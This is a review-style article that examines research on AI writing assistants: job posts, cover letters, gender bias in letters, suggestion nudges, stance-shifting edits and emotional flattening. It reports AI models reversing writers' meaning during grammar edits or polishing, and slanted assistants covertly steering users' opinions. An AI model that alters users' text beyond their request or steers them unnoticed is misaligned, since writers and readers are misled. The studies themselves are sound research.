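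The researchers also had the model write drafts for the employers in the control group, who never saw them. On a similarity scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the posts these employers wrote scored 0.30 against the unseen drafts, while posts by employers who had the offer scored 0.65. Employers without the offer therefore wrote something quite different from what the model would have given them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the model based the unseen drafts on the job title, budget and list of skills, without a description in the employer's own words.

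The hiring figures alone don't establish that the generic text caused the fall in hires per post. If the extra posts had led to no hires and every other post had done as well as before, hires per post would have fallen by 16%, which is about what happened. Some of the extra posts probably did lead to hires, in which case other posts must have done worse. Wiles and Horton think the tool both attracted employers who cared less about hiring and led serious employers to put less detail into their posts.

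One result does favor the view that assistants help people who find writing hard. In the 2024 version, when employers wrote their own posts, those from countries where English is not the main language received significantly fewer applications than others, and the AI drafts narrowed the gap. More applicants help an employer who had trouble describing the job only if some of them are suitable.

### How a cheap draft stops showing that an employer is serious

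A detailed job post takes time to write. An employer who needs a programmer by Monday will usually spend that time, while one just curious about who is available may give up halfway. Jobseekers can therefore take the length and detail of a post as a sign that the job is real, even though serious employers don't write at length to prove that they are serious. In the control group, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote a longer one and attracted more applicants.

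Employers can now use AI to turn two sentences into a full-length post, so some of the curious ones who would have given up now publish one. Many serious employers see a draft that looks finished and leave out the details they would otherwise have added, so their posts now look much like those of the curious employers.

Suppose that 60 employers who intended to hire used to write detailed posts, and 10 who were only curious wrote two lines each. A jobseeker who applied only to the detailed posts would have wasted no applications on the curious employers. If the tool brings in 20 more curious employers and makes every post look alike, 30 of the 90 posts are from curious employers, and a third of the jobseeker's applications go to them.

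Wiles and Horton found evidence of this change. MIT Sloan reports that the AI-drafted job posts were all roughly the same length, and that those employers spent the least time on attracted more applicants. In the 2024 version of the paper, employers offered an AI draft received 106,565 more applications in total than the control group but did not make more hires.

Wiles and Horton estimate that the welfare losses per post were six times as large as the employers' time savings. Employers without the tool spent about eight minutes on a post, so a 44% reduction saved about three and a half minutes. A jobseeker can easily lose more than that on one application to an employer who won't hire anyone. The estimate depends on how much you value jobseekers' time, but halving that value would still leave the losses at about three times the savings.

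This is a problem for the argument that help is harmless when the writer asks for it and approves the result. The employers got what they asked for, and most were apparently content to publish it, but readers, who had no say, were worse off. Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, to use the tool. This would discourage people who don't intend to hire, but it wouldn't make the drafts more specific.

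### Whether cover letters still inform employers

Cover letters are a harder test than résumés because an applicant is supposed to explain why they want a particular job. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a tool, introduced by the marketplace Freelancer.com in April 2023, that generated a cover letter tailored to the job description with one click. They had data on about 5.5 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs. They estimated the tool's effect by comparing how results changed for workers whose membership plan included it and for workers whose plan did not, rather than through a randomized experiment.

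They measure how well a letter fits a job by the overlap in keywords between the two texts. Before the tool arrived, letters with more overlap were more likely to win the job. Using the tool greatly increased the overlap and raised the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, from an average of 7%. That estimate is uncertain, and the effect faded after two months.

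Workers who had written poorly matched letters before improved the most, so the letters became more alike in quality. After the launch, the correlation between a letter's overlap with the job description and the employer's decision to contact the applicant fell by 51%. Employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage. The tool may not be the only cause, because workers wrote just 17% of letters with it. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so some of the other letters were probably AI-written too.

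Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a version of the signaling model. The quality of a letter is the sum of the applicant's ability, a boost from AI if they have it, and chance. Employers see only the total. In the researchers' simulations, ability and chance vary equally, the boost is one point, and half of all applicants have AI. With these values, an employer who saw a letter two points better than average before AI would estimate that the applicant was one point better than average in ability. Once AI is available, there is a 68% chance that the writer of the same letter had it, and the estimate falls to 0.66. Someone who wrote an equally good letter without AI gets the same lower estimate, because the employer can't tell the difference.

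The keyword measure can't show whether the letters expressed more of what the applicants meant. A letter that repeats the words of the job description will score well even if it contains no more information about the applicant.

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues examined the parts of application letters separately. They had 137 students at two Dutch universities apply for entry-level jobs at four large companies in spring 2024. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

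Letters written with ChatGPT received slightly higher grades overall, mainly for their openings and closings. The section on the applicant's motivation did not improve significantly, although students asked for help with its content in 73% of the conversations. The recruiters also did not find the letters clearer. ChatGPT cut the rate of language errors by almost 40%, but it used longer words, and the letters scored 12% lower on a standard measure of reading ease. The résumé tool, by contrast, had made text both more correct and easier to read.

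The recruiters were no more likely to want to interview students who had used ChatGPT. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to clarity and motivation mattering most for that decision. With only 137 students, the study could have missed a modest effect on interviews. But the pattern makes sense because, although a model can write a good opening for almost anyone, a convincing account of why a student wants a particular job depends on things only that student can supply.

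In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five of the letters. Some had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT, and they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Others knew which ones did, and they gave higher grades to the letters written without ChatGPT, especially the best ones, than the recruiters who had to guess. Both groups gave the same grades to the letters written with ChatGPT. The recruiters who knew seem to have rewarded people for writing alone rather than penalized them for using AI. The result for the best letters is based on only four letters, two written with ChatGPT and two without.

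In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and colleagues asked 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, half of them in a field they knew and half in a field they didn't. Each person wrote a version alone and could then improve it with ChatGPT. Employers and investors estimated how likely it was that each writer was a real expert. When the writers had access to ChatGPT, the employers and investors made errors that were 4% to 9% larger and were more willing to pay for a background check or market research.

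Access to ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate about writers from countries where English is not a primary language. ChatGPT helped the experts among these writers more than the non-experts, perhaps because the experts knew enough about the subject to direct it and recognize a good answer.

In the researchers' model, both results depend on who gains more from AI. Suppose an expert writing alone scores 7 and a non-expert scores 5. If AI adds one point for the expert and two for the non-expert, the gap shrinks from two points to one, and evaluators make more mistakes. If it adds three points for the expert and one for the non-expert, the gap grows to four. Accuracy also falls in the model when both groups gain equally on average, because individual gains vary and evaluators can't see how much of a pitch is due to AI.

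The experiment probably overstates the average loss of accuracy in real hiring, because it required everyone to write as an expert in a field they didn't know, which most job applicants don't do. Still, it shows that generated text can clarify what a writer knows, so whether an assistant corrects or generates text doesn't determine whether it helps writers say what they mean.

### When help clarifies and when it replaces

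A better criterion is whether people who mean different things still end up with different texts. A spelling tool easily meets this criterion, because two jobseekers with different careers put different facts into their résumés, and the corrections leave those facts intact. ChatGPT also meets it when it gives the expert writing in a second language better sentences for knowledge that others lack. But if two employers with different jobs to fill and different expectations both receive a job post asking for attention to detail and time management, the text no longer expresses what either of them in particular wanted.

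By this standard, what the writer puts in matters more than which tool they use, but longer input isn't always enough. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a list of bullet points did little to keep the model close to the writer, while a full paragraph did much more. A person who has written the whole argument has already decided what to emphasize and how firmly to put it, but a list of reasons leaves those decisions to the model.

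Editing the draft can restore some of what is missing. Most workers in the study by Cui and colleagues sent the generated letter with little or no change. When the same worker spent longer than usual editing, the chance of an offer was higher by 0.31 percentage points for each standard deviation of editing time, about half the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. The extra time may not be the cause, because people probably spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them. But a worker who edits can add a relevant project that the model had no information about.

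Approving text is weaker evidence of what someone means than writing or editing it. An employer who leaves "time management skills" in a draft job post may have wanted them all along, may see no reason to take them out, or may not have considered the matter until reading the draft. In the last case, the employer had no view for the assistant to clarify, so the assistant added one to the post.

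## The view that influence is unavoidable and should be chosen

The third view holds that any suggestion an assistant makes will influence the writer, because it offers some words and leaves out others. If an assistant hadn't suggested "time management skills" for a job post, it would have suggested another phrase that also favored one quality over others. People writing alone have habits that aren't neutral either. On this view, whoever builds the assistant should decide which values its suggestions favor, rather than leave that to the training data.

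### Warm women and able men

Reference letters are the standard example of a leaning that nobody chose. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and the open model Alpaca write more than 10,000 letters from short biographies. They had swapped names and genders in the biographies so that the same career could belong to a man or a woman. A classifier labeled each sentence in the letters "agentic" (about leading, achieving or acting independently) or "communal" (about helping and getting along with others).

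Both models wrote significantly more agentic letters for men than for women. Given the same biography, ChatGPT called a woman "great to work with" and a man "a standout in the industry". The models also made up details, and in women's letters these details were even less agentic than the letter as a whole. The bias was consistent but modest, a gap of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by the reported statistics.

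Those models are long out of date. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5 in October 2025. They wrote 30 pairs of requests for letters recommending applicants for orthopedic surgery training, changing only whether the applicant was "Hannah" or "Eric". Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, while communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88%.

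Mao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ChatGPT's letters differ systematically by gender, because Hannah's contained more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication. The evidence is thin. They compared 30 measures, so one or two would probably differ by chance, and none of the three differences reappeared when they repeated the test with the name "Alex", although that test did find more "prosocial" words for women. But 30 pairs are too few to rule out a gap as small as the one in 2023. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), an audit of German résumés written by several families of models, likewise found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words.

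Stereotypes persist in other kinds of text. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models for persuasive messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and varied only the recipient's gender. Every model, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, tended to write more warmly and politely to women and more directly to men. The difference was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1.

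The pattern is also mixed when models evaluate people. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model acting as hiring manager was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended paying her less. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had models summarize the care records of 617 older people, with a male and a female version of each record. Meta's Llama 3 treated the two versions alike, while Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's. An organization that switches models may therefore change the gender bias in its documents without knowing it.

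### What people write without help

People who want designers to choose the influence can point out that switching the assistant off doesn't remove stereotypes from what people write. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé III asked 414 people to continue short stories on an imitation phone keyboard. Those who saw no suggestions made the president a man almost 15 times as often as a woman, and the doctor a man about six times as often. When the keyboard always suggested a woman, the ratios fell to 2.4 and 1.2.

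The same study shows why a designer has to choose a target. About 26% of detectives in the United States were women in 2023. Baumler and Daumé III estimate that if a keyboard suggested a female detective 26% of the time, people would write one in only 18% of stories, because they reject those suggestions more often. To reach 26% in the finished stories, the keyboard would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time. A designer could aim for 26%, 50%, or whatever share people write unaided. The researchers leave open which is fair.

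Invented characters may bring out stereotypes that professionals avoid when they describe someone they know. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* found no significant gender difference overall in 431 letters recommending applicants for neurology training, although full professors used more gendered language about men. But *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that software could guess an applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy after the researchers removed names and pronouns. A cue that reveals gender doesn't necessarily harm the applicant, so what people write by default is probably worse in some settings than in others.

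### Jennifer and John

In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) built an assistant designed to counter gender stereotypes. They recruited 672 US adults online to compare two applicants for an entry-level financial analyst job. The résumés of "Jennifer" and "John" had the same degree, grades and test scores, but Jennifer did yoga and John played soccer. Participants read both résumés, then wrote about 150 words on each applicant from memory. When they pressed the tab key, GPT-4o suggested short phrases to continue the sentence. They had to look at suggestions at least eight times but did not have to use any.

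Suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group of writers got phrases about competence, such as "confident in financial analysis", and another got phrases about warmth, such as "social, friendly and approachable". A control group got neutral phrases, such as "organized and responsible". The assistant suggested praise or criticism depending on which the writer had begun. For a criticism, the competence version might suggest "takes charge too much" and the warmth version "hesitant to take the lead".

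Compared with neutral suggestions, suggested competence phrases raised the share of competence words in Jennifer's evaluation by 3 percentage points, or about five words, and lowered the share of warmth words by 1.8 points. Suggested warmth phrases raised the share of warmth words by 3 points and lowered the share of competence words by 0.6 points.

Participants' opinions of Jennifer's competence changed much less. They rated the applicants on a scale from 1 to 7, with John at one end and Jennifer at the other. Competence phrases moved the technical skill rating 0.22 points toward Jennifer, which was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.093), and had no reliable effect on ratings of her experience, confidence or leadership. Warmth phrases significantly lowered her technical skill rating by 0.28 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that competence phrases led people to evaluate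 Jennifer as more competent, but this effect is much clearer in what participants wrote than in their ratings.

Of about 220 people in each group, 98 in the competence group and 75 in the warmth group chose Jennifer as the person they would trust to lead a difficult project (p = 0.030). The competence group did not differ reliably from the control group, so the result doesn't show that competence phrases work better than neutral ones.

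The remaining decisions came out as follows.

| | Competence phrases | Neutral phrases | Warmth phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would hire Jennifer | 44.6% | 41.5% | 39.7% |
| Would enjoy working with Jennifer more than John | 126 people | 149 people | 158 people |
| Average salary for Jennifer | $64,446 | $64,132 | $64,174 |
| Average salary for John | $64,802 | $65,116 | $64,845 |
| Salary gap | $356 | $984 | $671 |

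The differences in hiring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), and most people in every group chose John.

The study's salary result has attracted attention. According to the University of Chicago's account, the gap "largely disappeared" with competence phrases. Liu and colleagues tested the gap separately in each group and found it significant with neutral phrases (p = 0.002) and warmth phrases (p = 0.025), but not with competence phrases (p = 0.278). These separate tests don't establish that competence phrases shrank the gap, because that requires the gaps to differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The control group's gap was $628 larger than the competence group's, but the reported figures imply a standard error of about $450 for that difference, so chance could well account for it. The gap was also smaller with warmth phrases than with neutral ones, which is the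 opposite of what the theory predicts.

### The backlash

Competence phrases had clearer drawbacks than benefits. Fewer people in the competence group said they would enjoy working with Jennifer than in the control group (p = 0.038) or the warmth group (p = 0.003). The competence group also rated her 0.39 points lower on warmth and 0.30 points lower on friendliness than the control group did.

Liu and colleagues see this as a possible case of gender backlash, in which people penalize women for behavior they would accept from a man. A simpler explanation is that the assistant's suggestions made Jennifer seem unfriendly. Its list of criticisms for the competence group included "less approachable in group settings" and "less attuned to others' needs". Someone who has just written that Jennifer is unapproachable will probably rate her as less friendly, even without gender backlash. Pairing the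 competence phrases with neutral criticisms would help separate the two explanations. Even in the competence group, more than half of the participants still preferred Jennifer's company to John's.

### The same tool with other values

The main objection to choosing the influence is that the method works for any values. In the experiment, the warmth group used the same software with a different list of phrases, and thought less of Jennifer's technical skill as a result. An employer who believed that women belong in supporting roles could use that version.

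The evaluators might not notice. Most participants in the experiment didn't realize that the suggestions were meant to change how they described Jennifer, and one thought the study was about how people and AI "can collaborate productively". Hossain and colleagues found a starker result with a chatbot slanted toward stereotypes. Students who used it recommended typically female jobs in 70% of the career plans they wrote for women, compared with 15% for students who used a neutral chatbot. None of the 42 students who used the slanted chatbot reported anything unusual, and on average they thought it had influenced them slightly less than users of the neutral chatbot thought theirs had.

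Liu and colleagues reply that their assistant is a nudge, a small change in how options are presented that guides people without restricting them. They compare it to setting a printer to double-sided by default. Evaluators decide whether to ask for suggestions, whether to accept them and whom to hire. Many already want to be fair but find it hard to do so consistently, so the assistant helps them act on their own values.

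They concede that the comparison is imperfect because the assistant narrows the range of phrases an evaluator sees, and they suggest offering neutral phrases alongside the others. For real hiring, they propose that managers opt in after learning that the assistant may counter stereotypes. They leave open who would decide which stereotypes to counter.

This is a reasonable answer for evaluators who share the aim, but being free to reject a suggestion does little to protect the others from an influence they don't notice.

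The argument from unavoidability also has a gap. The designer had to favor something, because "organized and responsible" isn't a value-free description, but did not have to favor different things for Jennifer and John. The best reply is that the control group got neutral phrases for both applicants and still offered Jennifer $984 less, so treating the applicants alike left the evaluators' own bias in place. But whether an assistant should try to correct that bias is a separate question from whether it can avoid having any influence.

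Correcting it this way can also make the evaluation less accurate. For the competence and warmth versions, the researchers slightly altered the supervisor's letter in the model's copy of Jennifer's résumé to bring out the traits they wanted. The assistant therefore described a somewhat different Jennifer from the one participants had read about. In a real evaluation, the applicant might not be confident at all.

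### Telling people about the influence

If secrecy is the problem, the designer could announce which way the assistant leans, but people might then reject its suggestions, which would defeat the purpose. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people react.

Researchers asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts with autocomplete, on subjects such as a favorite food or a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. Some first saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", which the researchers had made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about topics such as family, work and religion. Autocomplete supplied 36.4% of the finished text for people who didn't see the chart and 23.8% for those who saw it right before writing.

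Two other groups answered the same questions about their own values before they saw the chart, and one of them saw the AI's answers next to their own. Neither group relied on the assistant significantly less than people who saw no chart. The average drop in reliance across all three groups was 20%.

The order of the tasks makes the larger drop hard to interpret. People who saw no chart answered the questions about their own values before writing, whereas the group with the large drop answered them afterwards. The fairest comparison is between the people who saw no chart and the group that answered first and then saw the same chart, and it showed no significant effect. The test for the large drop also appears to treat each person's two texts as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

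Most of the suggestions were neutral on the matters in the chart, so even if the drop is real, people were not responding to values they had found in the suggestions. The idea that the AI had values may have been enough to make people write more of the text themselves. A notice that an assistant suggests competence words for women would be much more specific, and evaluators might react to it differently.

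People who saw the chart still took almost a quarter of their text from the assistant, so the result doesn't mean that openness makes chosen influence useless. They relied on the assistant less, but that doesn't guarantee that they were less influenced. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warnings did not measurably reduce the shift in opinion.

Gao and colleagues also found that, among people who saw the chart, those whose social values differed more from the AI's relied on it less. This is desirable if the aim is consent, because people who disagree can decline the help. It is a drawback for an assistant meant to counter stereotypes, because an evaluator who thinks women are unsuited to finance would be among the most likely to ignore it.

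## Does editing change a text's meaning when nobody asks it to?

In the co-writing experiments, researchers told the assistants which side to take. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, and the three views lead to different predictions about its edits. If assistants steer writers, their edits should push texts on the same subject in the same direction. If assistants help writers say what they mean, arguments for and against nuclear power should both come back clearer, with their positions unchanged. People who think influence is unavoidable expect the edits to lean in some direction anyway, and want to know which one so that somebody can decide whether to keep it.

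### Essays about money and happiness

In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 55 people wrote with access to GPT-4o mini and a control group of 45 wrote alone. All 100 were native English speakers in the United States. A second model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Among people who had the assistant generate much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 40 of every 100 unaided essays had been neutral, about 68 of every 100 heavily assisted ones would have been.

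The researchers randomized access to the assistant, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no firm opinion on money may be the most willing to let a model write about it. Of the 55 people with access, only 27 were heavy users. The other 28 wrote essays much like the control group's. If those 28 also took sides as often as the control group did, access alone raised the neutral share by about a third (68.9% × 27/55). Among 100 people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

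Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought about money and happiness before the task, so it is hard to know whether a neutral essay replaced a participant's opinion or whether the participant didn't have one.

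### Three models revise the same drafts

The second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection because it uses existing drafts, from the 86 student essays written in 2021. The essays argued for or against self-driving cars, and the students revised them after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

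The researchers measured the change with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, where texts with similar content are close together. The distance between a draft and its revision shows how much the text changed, and the direction shows whether different texts changed in the same way. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, and into an area of the map that contained no human essays.

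When asked for a general revision, the models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models replaced personal experience with statistics and logical argument.

An edit meant only to correct grammar can change a text's meaning. In one sentence, a student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit removed the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, which now contradicts the conclusion.

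Models change a text's meaning even when asked only for grammar edits, a finding emphasized in the study's abstract, but the size of the change depends on what else they receive. With the instruction "Revise this essay for grammar" and no expert comments, the three models moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale. When Gemini and GPT-5 mini also had the comments, the shifts were 0.033 and 0.042, about three times as large. The comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that received them had two conflicting requests. Someone who pastes in a letter and asks for a grammar check is closer to the case without comments.

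The "minimal edits" condition is also less strict than its name suggests. The prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which encourages a model to replace every sentence. Claude changed the students' vocabulary more with this prompt than when it was simply asked to revise the essay.

AI assistants change a text much less when asked to correct its grammar than when asked to rewrite it, although even a grammar correction can reverse a sentence's meaning. This is only partly reassuring, because few people who ask for edits want just a grammar check.

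The shared direction of the arrows on the map is harder to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues think the models pushed essays toward supporting self-driving cars, and their examples fit that reading. But they present it as a qualitative finding and don't count how many essays changed sides. A shift from chatty first-person prose to formal prose would also make the arrows point the same way.

### Peer reviews

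To test whether professionals are more careful with their own work, Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. A commercial detector had classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one fully human-written review and one fully AI-written review, so both groups of reviews covered the same papers.

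The AI-written reviews gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human reviews on a scale from 0 to 10. That is a difference of 0.3, although the abstract reports "a full point". Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. The AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

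A shift in reviewing criteria could matter more than a 0.3-point difference in scores, because authors write for their reviewers. But the reviewers who used AI may also differ from those who didn't. Someone who delegates a review may have read the paper quickly and might have been generous even without AI. Nobody knows what these reviewers asked the model to do, and some may have told it which score to justify.

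### Measuring a lean

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, built a measure that distinguishes "for" from "against", which an embedding distance does not. They took human-written texts on 13 contested topics and had nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families turn them into social media posts. Eight have weights that anyone can download, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

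For six topics, the model received a real tweet and had to improve it, polish it or make it more engaging. For eight topics, it had to draft a post from a one-sentence argument (abortion appears in both sets). In every case, the system prompt included an instruction to make the post clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The score depends on whether the text's embedding is closer to the average embedding of human texts labeled "in favor" or to the average of those labeled "against". The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's.

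In one of the tweets, a feminist wrote that trying to make the world better for everyone apparently "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B rewrote this as "being a vocal advocate for equality makes me unapologetically beautiful". The original scored 0.704 and the edited version scored 0.965. The bias of the edit is the difference, +0.261.

An assistant might make every post more emphatic, so a positive bias on one post doesn't establish that it favors one side. Suppose an edit moves a favorable post from 0.70 to 0.80 and a critical one from 0.30 to 0.20. The biases are +0.10 and −0.10, which average to zero. If the critical post moves from 0.30 to 0.40 instead, the average is +0.10, and the assistant favors one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of favorable and critical posts where they had enough, up to 200 of each per topic. They generated 15 edited versions of every post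 and estimated the average bias with a statistical model that accounts for the repeated edits.

### Which way the edits lean

The models mostly leaned in the same direction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in their own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, that the edits favored gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and went against atheism and the death penalty.

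The main analysis excludes edits that reversed a text's position, because a user would be unlikely to post them. These reversals were common for some models and went in one direction more often than the other. The table gives the percentage of texts that changed sides for one small open model and for GPT-5.6 Luna. For gun control and the death penalty, the models drafted posts from arguments. For the other topics, they edited tweets.

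| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | <1% | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | 1% | 15% |
| Gun control | <1% | 32% | 1% | 21% |
| Death penalty | 22% | <1% | 11% | 2% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Hillary Clinton | 1% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 3% | 4% |

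In one of the more startling reversals, the writer had asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider "a 60+ woman as president". Qwen3 32B turned this into praise for such a candidate as "a testament to resilience, wisdom, and redefining what leadership looks like". Other reversals may be scoring errors. On feminism, the classifiers misjudged 18% of the human-written tweets, so readers should treat the 19% figure for GPT-5.6 Luna in particular with some caution.

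Models' stated opinions only partly predict the bias in their edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored the statements in the same way as the edited tweets. The correlation between stated opinions and bias in the edited tweets was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Atheism was an exception to the pattern, because the models wrote favorably about it when asked but tended to edit tweets about it in the direction of religion.

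A company that wants to know how its assistant edits therefore has to measure the edits rather than ask the model for its opinions.

The atheism results may also help explain the cause. When Gemma 3 12B edited tweets, it leaned in favor of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which fits a tendency to make everything sound upbeat better than it fits a political bias. Upbeat posts about a politician tend to be supportive, and upbeat posts about God tend to be religious, while many atheist tweets are sarcastic or dismissive. Gemma rewrote one tweet that denied Jesus was real as a post about how his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today".

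If cheerfulness is the cause, the lean on a topic depends partly on which side usually sounds more cheerful. But cheerfulness can't easily explain the death penalty results, because opposing executions is no more cheerful than supporting them, and those posts started from plain arguments rather than sarcastic tweets. The lean probably comes from both a tendency toward positive language and some opinions learned in training.

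### Meaning or surface wording?

The classifier scores measure how much a text resembles other texts on one side, which isn't quite the same as how strongly its writer holds a view. The writer whose score rose by 0.261 was a feminist in both versions. The edit removed the hurt and the irony, and a reader might well say that this changed her meaning but not her position.

Averaging over both sides solves part of this problem, because greater clarity alone should push favorable and critical posts apart, but it doesn't correct for differences in style between the sides. If people who tweet against feminism write more crudely than people who tweet for it, polishing any tweet will make a classifier trained on those tweets rate it as more feminist.

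Tsirtsis and colleagues ran two checks on whether their measure reflects stance or only style. First, they used classifiers trained on tweets about abortion to score the one-sentence arguments, and classifiers trained on the arguments to score the tweets. Accuracy stayed at 83% to 84%, so the classifiers had learned something about the two positions that held across different kinds of text. Second, they told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views before it edited the tweets, and the bias moved in the expected directions. With conservative instructions, the lean in favor of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. The measure responds to real changes in stance, but some of the lean under neutral instructions could still be due to style.

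Human readers could settle the matter, but Tsirtsis and colleagues had no human participants, which they list as a limitation. Abdulhai and colleagues also used a model to judge stance. In the closest experiment with human readers, by Röttger and colleagues, readers found writers more extreme when AI had helped with the paragraph. This suggests that people do perceive a change in stance, though more extreme views on both sides would not be a shift toward either one.

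An inexpensive test could check the classifier results. Raters would see either the original or the edited version of a post, without knowing which, and rate its writer's stance from strongly against to strongly in favor. If edited posts on feminism received higher average ratings than the originals, for critical and favorable posts alike, the classifiers would be right. If ratings stayed the same while classifier scores rose, the lean would mostly reflect changes in vocabulary.

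An edit can also change a text's emphasis while keeping its subject and main claims. That may be why LLMs appeared to leave overall meaning intact in the large analysis reported by Nature Asia but not in these studies.

### Flattened feeling

Emotional tone is part of what a text conveys, and the best-known result is that rewriting weakens it. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* describes a February 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, in which Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and compared the sentiment before and after. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both moved toward neutral. The same happened with Amazon reviews, with several models, and when the researchers told a model to preserve the sentiment. According to DIGIT, they used GPT-4 for the rephrasing and VADER, a dictionary-based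 tool, to score sentiment.

Dampening shifts the average emotion whenever one side is larger, even though it treats both sides alike. Suppose 80 people post angry tweets that score −0.8 and 20 post happy ones that score +0.8, for an average of −0.48. If an assistant halves the emotion in every tweet, the average becomes −0.24, and anyone who tracks public feeling through these tweets will conclude that people have calmed down. Wang and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they repeated earlier studies of climate change opinion with rephrased tweets and got notably different results.

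Two remedies partly worked. A statistical model could estimate the original sentiment from the rephrased text, and further training made a language model better at preserving the sentiment.

Results for longer texts are less consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the three models used 37% to 54% more positive emotional words and 24% to 38% more negative ones in the student essays. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had older models improve several collections of arguments, including the same student essays. English texts became less positive overall, while short German texts became more positive.

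The results may differ because the studies measured emotion differently. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a fixed list, and a dry sentence about benefits and risks can contain several of them. Huber and Niklaus used software that classifies the sentiment of the text. The requests also differed, and asking a model to make a tweet engaging calls for more enthusiasm than asking it to rephrase one. Dampening is therefore well supported for rephrased tweets and reviews, but not for AI editing in general.

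Huber and Niklaus also found that the rewritten arguments scored higher for persuasiveness and coherence. Language models did the scoring, so the result may partly reflect a bias toward their own kind of prose.

### One line in Grok's instructions

A lean can also come from the company that deploys a model. On X, users can press an "Explain this post" button, and xAI's model Grok supplies background in three bullet points. X publishes Grok's instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature. They selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, requested five explanations of each, and had GPT-5.4 classify the resulting 1,170 bullet points.

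When Grok explained pro-choice posts, 35% of its points supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated explanations of the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones by 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

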